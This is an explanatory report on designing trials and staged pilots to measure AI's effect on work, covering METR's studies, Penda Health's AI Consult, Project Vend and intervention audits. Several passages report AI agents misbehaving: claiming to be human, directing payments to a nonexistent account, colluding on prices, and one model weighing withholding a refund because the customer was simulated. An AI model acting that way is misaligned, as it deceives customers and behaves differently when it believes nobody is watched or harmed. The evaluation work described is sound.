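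The best remedy for unfinished tasks is to have somebody finish them. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can assume a long time for every missing task in one group and a short time in the other, then reverse the assumption and check whether the conclusion changes. METR did something similar in its first trial for the roughly 12% of tasks whose review was unfinished when the study ended. Even with extreme assumptions, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

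### METR's later designs

In February 2026, METR listed several replacements, including running shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to AI or no AI. It also planned to use more surveys and records of real work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design from November. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tuned a model (gave an existing model further training). METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

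Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, and nobody could withhold a task, so it avoids the two main faults of the second trial. But METR did not have participants work on their own projects. One script cannot represent research in general, and the 1.8 is the gain over an older model, not over working without AI.

Another approach is to examine a company's internal evidence, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take the conclusions largely on trust, whereas METR published the data from both of its trials.

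### How many tasks a trial needs

Task times vary enormously, and a few very long tasks can dominate an average. Experimenters therefore usually analyse the logarithm of the time, so that going from one hour to two counts the same as going from four to eight. To detect an r-fold change, the number of tasks in each arm (the group with AI or the group without) is approximately

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / (ln r)²

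The standard deviation σ measures how much log time varies between tasks in the same arm. With σ at 1, about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as a typical one. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, while z₂ depends on power, the chance of detecting a real effect, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

For a 1.2-fold change with σ at 1, this gives 2 × 2.8² / 0.182², or about 470 tasks per arm. For a twofold change, it gives only 33.

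| Change in time | σ = 1, 5% significance | σ = 0.6, 5% significance | σ = 1, 0.5% significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 470 | 170 | 800 |
| 1.5-fold | 96 | 35 | 162 |
| Twofold | 33 | 12 | 56 |

The middle column shows why METR collected forecasts, which take a developer perhaps a minute each to write down and can save hundreds of tasks if they are good. The confidence interval for METR's first trial, from +2% to +39%, implies that σ was about 0.6 after allowing for the forecasts. Even with the forecasts, the trial's 246 tasks gave it a little under a two-in-three chance of detecting a 1.2-fold change.

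The last column follows *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because false results in a young field can set bad precedents. METR's first result would not meet that standard, since its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03. A 0.5% level requires 70% more tasks than a 5% level. The extra tasks may be justified in a study that will influence regulation, but a firm choosing a coding tool may reasonably accept 5%, because it loses money by missing a real benefit as well as by believing in a false one.

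These numbers are for a single overall comparison. The guidelines advise planning for about four times the sample, or nearly 1,900 tasks per arm here, to test whether AI helps junior staff more than senior staff. METR similarly cautioned that its own breakdowns by type of task and developer were only suggestive evidence.

### Tasks, people, teams or rollout dates

METR randomised tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI, and differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out. Randomising by task needs the fewest tasks, but it lets one arm affect the other. A developer may learn something from an agent and use it later in a task without AI, or write code by hand while an agent works on another task. Developers also knew that any task they submitted might have to be done without AI, which led them to withhold some.

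If the experimenter assigns each person to AI or no AI for the whole trial, the choice of tasks matters less, because the assignment doesn't change from task to task. But METR expects even more people to refuse, since anyone who joins may lose AI altogether. The trial also has to be larger, because 15 tasks from one developer tell the experimenter less than 15 tasks from 15 developers. The sample has to grow by the factor

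1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of tasks per developer and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between developers. With 15 tasks each and an ICC of 0.1, the factor is 2.4. Detecting a 1.2-fold change then takes about 1,130 tasks per arm instead of 470, from 76 developers.

Colleagues can still affect each other's results. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events from 718 firms and found that coding agents raised coding productivity but that the gain did not fully reach the firms' output. Reviews took longer, more of the code needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. METR's first trial counted the author's time after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but left out the reviewer's time. If an agent saves its user an hour but adds 40 minutes to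 a colleague's work, a trial that times only the user will measure three times the true saving.

Randomising whole teams keeps most of that burden inside one arm if team members review each other's code. With eight people per team, 15 tasks each and an ICC of 0.05 between teams, detecting a 1.2-fold change requires about 28 teams (224 people) in each arm. Few firms have that many comparable teams, and a manager whose team loses AI for a quarter may object on the whole team's behalf.

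Firms that introduce a tool gradually can instead randomise the order in which teams receive it. Every team gets the tool eventually, so people have less reason to drop out. Suppose one group of teams receives an agent in March and the other in June. From February to May, the first group's output rises from 10 finished tasks a week to 13, and the second's from 9 to 10. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or two tasks a week. Subtracting the second group's increase removes anything that affected both groups, such as a quiet season. The comparison ends in June, so the trial can't show effects that take longer than three months to appear.

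Most evidence from rollouts comes from cases where the order of adoption was not random. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* compares firms that adopted AI at different times, which the firms chose themselves. Its findings can still be right if early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths, but firms that were about to grow may have bought AI sooner. A company that already plans a gradual introduction could remove this doubt with little extra effort by drawing lots to decide who gets AI first.

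The guidelines recommend matching the unit of randomisation to how people influence each other. For individual work with little review, randomising tasks or people may be enough. If the main burden of AI falls on reviewers, the unit has to be the team, even though that requires a much larger trial.

### Models that change and controls that leak

In July and August 2025, researchers led by RAND interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of AI's effect on human performance. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports nine recurring difficulties from these interviews, most of them familiar from trials in other fields. The only one the researchers judged entirely new is that the AI can change during the study without anyone telling the experimenter. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing far more requests than when the team designed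 its experiment, though its name had not changed.

If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between arms stays fair, but the result averages the effects of both versions. An agent that saves 10% of the time before an update and 30% afterwards will show a saving of about 20%, which is true of neither version. The guidelines recommend pinning the version, which means the provider keeps one fixed copy available until the trial ends. In a live project, participants then have to work with an ageing tool while their colleagues move on to newer versions. If the provider won't pin the version or participants won't accept an old one, the experimenter can record the version used for each task and randomise tasks within short periods, so that each version has its own comparison group.

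People in the control group may use AI anyway. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that patients who don't receive the drug in a clinical trial probably can't get it elsewhere, but anyone with an internet connection can find a chatbot. Suppose tasks take ten hours by hand and six with AI. If 90% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use it, the averages are 6.4 and 8.8 hours, and the measured saving is 27% instead of 40%.

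The interviewees suggested lending the control group restricted laptops, or letting people admit at the end that they used AI without losing their pay. Some would then exclude those who broke the rules. This could bias the result, because the people most tempted to cheat may be those whom AI helps most or those with the hardest tasks. The guidelines keep everyone in their randomly assigned group for the main result, and use records of actual AI use for a secondary estimate.

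An experimenter also has to decide what "without AI" means. Programmers had automatic code completion long before language models, and METR's control group kept search engines, some of which use AI. In a firm where every office program contains an AI assistant, a control group with no AI may be working in a way that no longer exists. The control group should have whatever tools the staff would use if the firm rejected the new one.

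Skill changes during a trial as well. One interviewee expected that complete novices would gain little from AI at first but might do well after six months of practice. The guidelines recommend measuring people's experience with AI beforehand and balancing it between the arms. That does not address the loss of older skills. Suppose a job takes six hours with AI and once took eight by hand, but a developer who is out of practice now needs ten by hand. The measured speed-up is 1.67 times, but the developer is only 1.33 times as fast as before. METR raised this possibility after finding that the one participant with more than 50 hours' experience of the Cursor editor was faster with AI.

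Not every guideline suits live work. One is to give both arms identical interfaces, with the AI features disabled for the control group, so that a better layout does not count as an effect of AI. But a firm deciding whether to buy a product needs to know the effect of the whole product, including its layout. The guidelines are also untested as a set, and according to their own text, nobody has yet shown that following them improves research.

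### When a trial finds no difference

Six of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were in biology, and the results of such studies need careful description. A study on a computer can test whether people with AI answer questions better or write better plans. A laboratory study tests whether they can do the practical work, which also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. AI might improve people's answers and plans without improving their laboratory work. One interviewee complained that AI companies' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a planning exercise.

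Laboratory work is also expensive, which tends to keep trials small. If a small trial finds no significant difference, that may mean that AI did not help or that the trial had too little power to detect the benefit. The median study in the interviews had 110 participants. If AI raises the success rate from 30% to 40%, a trial of that size with two equal groups will detect the improvement only about one time in five.

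Reporting the interval settles most of this dispute. Suppose 17 of 55 people succeed without AI and 21 of 55 with it. The difference is about 7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from −10 to +25. The difference is not significant, but the result doesn't support the conclusion that AI gives no help, because the interval includes an increase of 25 points, which might matter a great deal. To support that conclusion, the experimenter has to state in advance the smallest increase that would be worrying and recruit enough people to rule it out. Even then, the result covers only the task in the study. As another interviewee pointed out, finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on the others.

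### Adding an AI-only arm

Both of METR's trials estimated uplift rather than the human contribution. In the first trial, AI made the developers slower, so uplift in speed was negative, but the human contribution was probably positive. METR had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on some of the same projects, could often write the core of a solution while leaving out documentation, tests or the required style. Projects with high standards would have rejected much of that work, so the developers were still contributing a great deal.

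To measure both quantities, the experimenter can assign tasks at random to three arms: a person alone, a person with AI, and the AI alone. Human time is no longer a suitable outcome, because the AI-only arm uses almost none. The experimenter can instead set a limit of, say, two working hours for the arms with people and count how many results the project's maintainers would accept.

Developers should write each task description before the coin toss, because they will probably add detail if they know that it will go to the third arm, where the agent has nobody to answer its questions. The agent should work on a copy of the project, under the same rules for compute budgets and blind grading as in a test on set tasks, and no maintainer should judge their own work. The third arm increases the number of tasks by half, but it takes little of the developers' time apart from reviewing, and nobody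 has to give up AI for it.

Even a three-arm trial starts after somebody has chosen the task. In METR's first trial, developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 because they proved too hard and five because they no longer mattered. If somebody drops a task after finding a better goal, as the library's developer did, the trial records only that the task was dropped. Measuring this judgement would mean randomising people or teams for months and having someone value everything they produced, including work nobody had planned at the start.

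## Staging a pilot from observation to real responsibility

A trial result applies to the arrangement tested, but a firm often wants to go further and give the AI work that people still did during the trial. A staged pilot gives the AI more responsibility in steps, with a measured condition for each step. The firm should write down the conditions before the pilot starts, because staff who are used to a tool can easily find reasons to accept a disappointing result.

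### Five steps

Suppose the library wants an agent to fix faults that readers report on its website. The table shows one possible pilot. The thresholds are invented, and a firm should choose its own based on how serious a mistake would be.

| Step | What staff do | What to log | Condition for moving on | Reason to go back or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Fix faults as usual, without seeing the agent's fixes | Both fixes, and any information the agent lacked | Blinded graders accept 85% of the agent's fixes, and none of 300 would do serious damage | The agent needs information that nobody can supply |
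| Advice | See the agent's fix and use, change or ignore it | Whether they opened it, what they changed, time spent | Staff with advice work faster than staff without it, at the same quality | Staff ignore good fixes or adopt bad ones |
| Action after approval | Approve or refuse each fix before it goes live | Each decision and its reason, reading time, time the agent waited | Staff refuse at least 90% of bad fixes | Staff approve fixes without reading them |
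| Action with spot checks | Check a random tenth of fixes after they go live | Errors found, how long they were live, whether staff could undo them | At most 2% of fixes contain an error over three months | A serious failure, or an error rate above 2% |
| Wider use | Handle exceptions and check a smaller random sample | The same, separately for each site and group of staff | Each site stays within the limit | A site exceeds the limit, or the agent or its work changes |

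In shadow mode, the agent works on each new report but nobody uses the result. The library learns how well the agent handles reports as they arrive, including badly written ones and complaints about faults that don't exist. It also gets an AI-only score and a human-only score for the same live work. If a job has several stages, these scores are directly comparable only for the first stage. After that, the agent starts each stage from the staff's changes to the website, which differ from those it would have made.

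The library gets its first team score at the advice stage. If a random half of the staff receive the agent's fixes, the library can also find out whether people open them, have time to read them and can tell a good fix from a bad one.

Staff can ignore advice without delaying the work, but an unanswered approval request holds it up. At this step, the library can therefore measure how long the agent waits and how carefully people read when they are in a hurry. The approval rate alone is not very informative, because people may approve fixes without reading them. A second person has to review a random sample of approved fixes to estimate how many bad ones get through. If the agent makes few mistakes, the library can also add some known bad fixes to the queue and block them from going live.

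Under spot checks, fixes take effect before anyone reads them, so the library can measure how long errors stay live and whether staff can undo them. If staff check and correct a random sample of fixes, the difference in final quality between checked and unchecked fixes estimates what checking adds. Wider use then brings in people who did not volunteer for the pilot, and more work, which may overload the system or its reviewers.

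One agent can be on different steps for different actions. Anthropic classified nearly a million actions that agents took through its API and judged only 0.8% irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The library could keep requiring approval for irreversible actions while only spot-checking the agent's spelling corrections. Anthropic also argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, which is a good reason to skip approval for harmless, reversible actions. For riskier actions, a short period of approval is still a useful measurement because it shows which ones staff would refuse.

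### Tiers, testing levels and clinical guidance

Kulveit and colleagues describe three tiers of evaluation. The first is standalone benchmarks. The second is surrogates for team evaluation, such as simulated people, which let designers improve a collaboration quickly at moderate cost. The third is evaluation with real participants, which Kulveit and colleagues reserve for systems approaching deployment or for establishing a baseline in a new field, because not every new version of a model justifies the expense. The first two tiers belong before the pilot. Shadow mode resembles a standalone test on live cases, so the pilot provides third-tier evidence only from the advice step onwards.

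The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides testing differently in its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to stress-test an application, and field testing to study how people use it. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the first pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios, including a meal planner. Assessors annotated the conversations and testers filled in questionnaires.

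ARIA's field testing comes before a pilot or alongside shadow mode, because it isn't a live project. NIST defines it as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions". Many people use the application, which helps to show how often it affects them and whom it helps or harms. Red teaming adds people who try to make the system fail, whom a pilot with cooperative staff may never include.

Medicine has a reporting checklist, DECIDE-AI, for the stage at which clinicians first use an AI system with real patients. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. It covers clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Among other things, researchers have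 to describe the intended users and how the system will fit into patients' care. DECIDE-AI fits the advice step best, but it only covers what researchers should disclose, so they still have to decide which result is good enough to continue.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI adviser more thoroughly than most organisations have. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' notes for possible errors.

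In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe responses, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version ran automatically as clinicians typed. A green mark meant no concern and a yellow one offered advice. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could still overrule it.

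Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, recording alerts that nobody saw, so that Penda could compare the two groups. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference.

Shadow mode could not have revealed this. Penda's reviewers found the red alerts to be generally of high quality, so anyone who assumed clinicians would act on them would have predicted a large improvement. Penda learned by following clinicians through their work that the tool had become slow when many people used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the advice came too late.

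Penda made the tool faster and adjusted the prompts. From March, it also had respected colleagues coach their peers, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Because Penda made several improvements at about the same time, coaching alone may not account for the fall. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved at first but got worse again towards the end.

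Clinicians' reactions to the alerts also changed the work the tool assessed. The share of visits with a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Those who saw the alerts had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. A forecast based on shadow mode would therefore have overestimated the number of alerts.

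To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians rated records from 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had seen the tool's advice. From March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that about 49% of visits with the tool had such an error, compared with about 57% without it. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, with a confidence interval that included zero.

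These results have some weaknesses. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). They rated written records, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, and the extra time may have helped by itself. Patients did not report significantly better health. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

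Penda's safety reports included two deaths that reviewers thought the tool might have helped to prevent. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the red alerts. The other was an infant for whom the tool had recommended oxygen. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen that alert, because it was not yet recording acknowledgements. A pilot should therefore log both the advice and whether people saw it. Where lives are at stake, the organisation should also decide who will receive urgent alerts before it starts shadow mode, even though acting on them spoils the comparison.

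### A larger trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that began at 16 Penda clinics four days after this rollout ended. Researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Among the 9,347 patients analysed, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

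The two groups had very different numbers of patients at some clinics, so the raw percentages are hard to compare. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23%, with an interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. That range corresponds to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

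An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel had reservations about only 82 alerts, so at least 150 of the 232 that clinicians disregarded entirely must have contained acceptable advice. The clinicians' judgement may have protected some patients from bad advice, but it also prevented much sound advice from having any effect.

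Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which might have reduced the benefit. If the comparison group included clinicians who had used the tool during the rollout, those clinicians may also have kept some of what they had learned. Even so, the two studies are compatible. In both, physicians rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, and patients' health did not differ significantly.

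Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who referred an infant to a specialist for a heart defect and credited AI Consult with catching what she would otherwise have missed. Earlier diagnosis could matter greatly to that child without changing the rate of treatment failure in the first two weeks. But one case cannot show how often this happens.

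On this evidence, Penda could reasonably keep AI Consult as an adviser, but it would have little basis for letting the tool prescribe treatment by itself. No trial has tested that, and 4% of the reviewed alerts contained questionable advice.

### A shop with real customers

Project Vend gave an agent more freedom than AI Consult has, in a setting where mistakes did little harm. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses. It followed a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which language models ran an imaginary vending machine. GPT-4o played the suppliers, and a formula calculated daily sales from the price, weather, day of the week and range of products. In five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into an average of $2,218. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844.

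In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it lost money. Staff talked it into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

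The simulation was better at revealing confusion over a long task than weakness under social pressure. It could not have exposed the discounts, because simulated customers only bought or did not buy. It did give some warning of the confusion later seen in the real shop, where the agent claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. In one simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that it had closed the business, then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI.

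In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), weeks with a loss largely disappeared after the shop received newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, but staff found new weaknesses. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. When somebody reported shoplifting, the AI shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security officer for less than the minimum wage.

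Nobody can tell from the profits which change helped, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions over the same period and doesn't describe a clear division between the phases. Customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts. People still restocked the shelves and got the agents out of awkward deals, so the profits came from the work of both people and agents. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and they found more ways to get free goods.

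One addition was a second agent that acted as the shopkeeper's manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale instead of part of it. Tracking only discounts in a pilot would have missed these losses and made the manager look very successful.

Experience with real shops has since improved the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. But a model may treat simulated customers differently from real ones. Petersson (2026), in a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, described how Anthropic's Fable model considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and nobody would be harmed. However, simulation can test situations that never arise in a single office shop. Vending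 Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that models running competing machines began to coordinate their prices.

Petersson also described a way to combine the two approaches. Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, with the agent's full history, and simulates what follows. After a live AI-run radio station agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches, the company used copies of the station to estimate how often this would happen, repeating the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

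### Reading intervention counts

Firms often judge a pilot by how rarely people step in. Anthropic's own staff intervened less in late 2025, which is encouraging because success on their hardest tasks rose at the same time. But success on those tasks does not show whether staff were catching a larger or smaller share of the errors in their other work.

A count alone cannot distinguish a better agent from less attentive people. Suppose a firm records the following results, using audits of tasks that nobody had touched:

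| Per 100 tasks | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 20 | 8 |
| Untouched tasks | 80 | 92 |
| Errors found by audits of untouched tasks | 2% | 12% |
| Errors that got through | 1.6 | 11 |
| Total errors, if each intervention fixed one | 21.6 | 19 |
| Share of errors caught | 93% | 42% |

Interventions fell by 60%, but the agent's errors fell by only 12%. Interventions fell mainly because people caught a smaller share of the errors, and the number that got through rose almost sevenfold. Without the audits, the firm would probably have given the agent more responsibility just when it needed closer supervision.

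The calculation assumes that each intervention fixed one error and that each untouched task contained at most one. If only half the interventions fixed an error, the total would have risen from 11.6 to 15, and the agent would have got worse. People step in for many reasons besides fixing errors. In Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the person already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The log should therefore record the reason for each intervention.

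The mix of work and people affects the count too. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest API tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If a firm moves its agent to harder work, involvement may fall even though the agent is no more reliable. New Claude Code users also interrupt less than experienced ones, so adding many new staff can lower the average. Comparing the same kinds of task and the same people over time avoids both problems.

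The audited tasks have to be a random sample. If staff audit only the results that look suspicious, they will overestimate the error rate and still miss errors that look fine. With 100 audited tasks in each month, the difference between error rates of 2% and 12% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would need a much larger sample.

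### What 300 clean tasks establish

Serious failures may be so rare that a pilot never sees one. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failure in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 tasks produce no serious failure, the firm can say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the serious failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tasks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. One failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The firm needs 3,000 tasks without a serious failure to lower the limit to 0.1%.

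Even 1% may be too high. Penda records over 1,000 visits a day, so a rate just under 1% could mean almost ten serious failures every day. Its early audit sampled 100 cases and found no unsafe response in the 99 with enough documentation to assess, but the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%. The panel in the later trial rated 1.1% of red alerts plainly unsafe and inappropriate. The trial ratings covered a different version and type of response from the audit, but if the audit's true rate had also been 1.1%, a sample of 99 cases would have included no unsafe response about a third of the time. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

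The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If audits detect only half of them, the limit for 300 clean tasks is 2%. The rule further assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 300 tasks come from 30 customers and each customer's ten tasks succeed or fail together, the firm effectively has 30 observations and a limit of nearly 10%.

### When to measure again

Early results can be unusually good or bad because the tool is new. Some people try harder with a new tool, some have not yet learned to use it, and others enjoy trying to break it. Penda sensibly kept its first month, when people were still learning, separate from the main results. By contrast, Project Vend's customers became easier to deal with as they lost interest, so Anthropic had to find new people to put the agents under pressure.

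Sites that volunteer for a pilot are seldom typical. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier reminder system had helped raise its adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Korom and colleagues warn that another clinic might lack the equipment and support that made the tool work. Agweyu and colleagues point out that a clinic with lower standards would have more room to improve. A pilot could therefore overstate or understate the benefit at other sites, and a firm cannot correct for this by guesswork. It should include at least one ordinary site before wider use, and if it is expanding gradually anyway, it can choose the order of sites at random.

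A pilot also provides no evidence about work the agent never receives. If staff send the agent only easy fault reports, a low error rate does not support giving it the difficult ones. GPT-5.5, which runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, made a similar mistake when it concluded that the café's opening hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them.

The café also shows why changing models complicates the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it first and lost money, and GPT-5.5 appeared to do better, but Gemini ran it during the unusual demand that followed newspaper coverage of the opening. A firm that wants to know whether a new model is better should keep the old one on a random share of the work for a few weeks.

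A new model should first run in shadow mode beside the old one, which takes little extra work because the firm already has the tasks and graders. If it passes, the firm still has to repeat the steps that involve people. Staff who have learned where the old model goes wrong may check the wrong things in the new one's work, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. The firm should do the same after a major change to the agent's instructions, tools or permissions. It also needs new measurements for a new group of users or a new kind of task, even with the same model.

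Some changes happen unannounced, so the firm should continue random audits during wider use and set an expiry date for each result. If the audited error rate passes the agreed limit, the affected kind of task goes back to requiring approval while staff look for the cause. A sharp fall in interventions should trigger an extra audit, even if it looks like an improvement.
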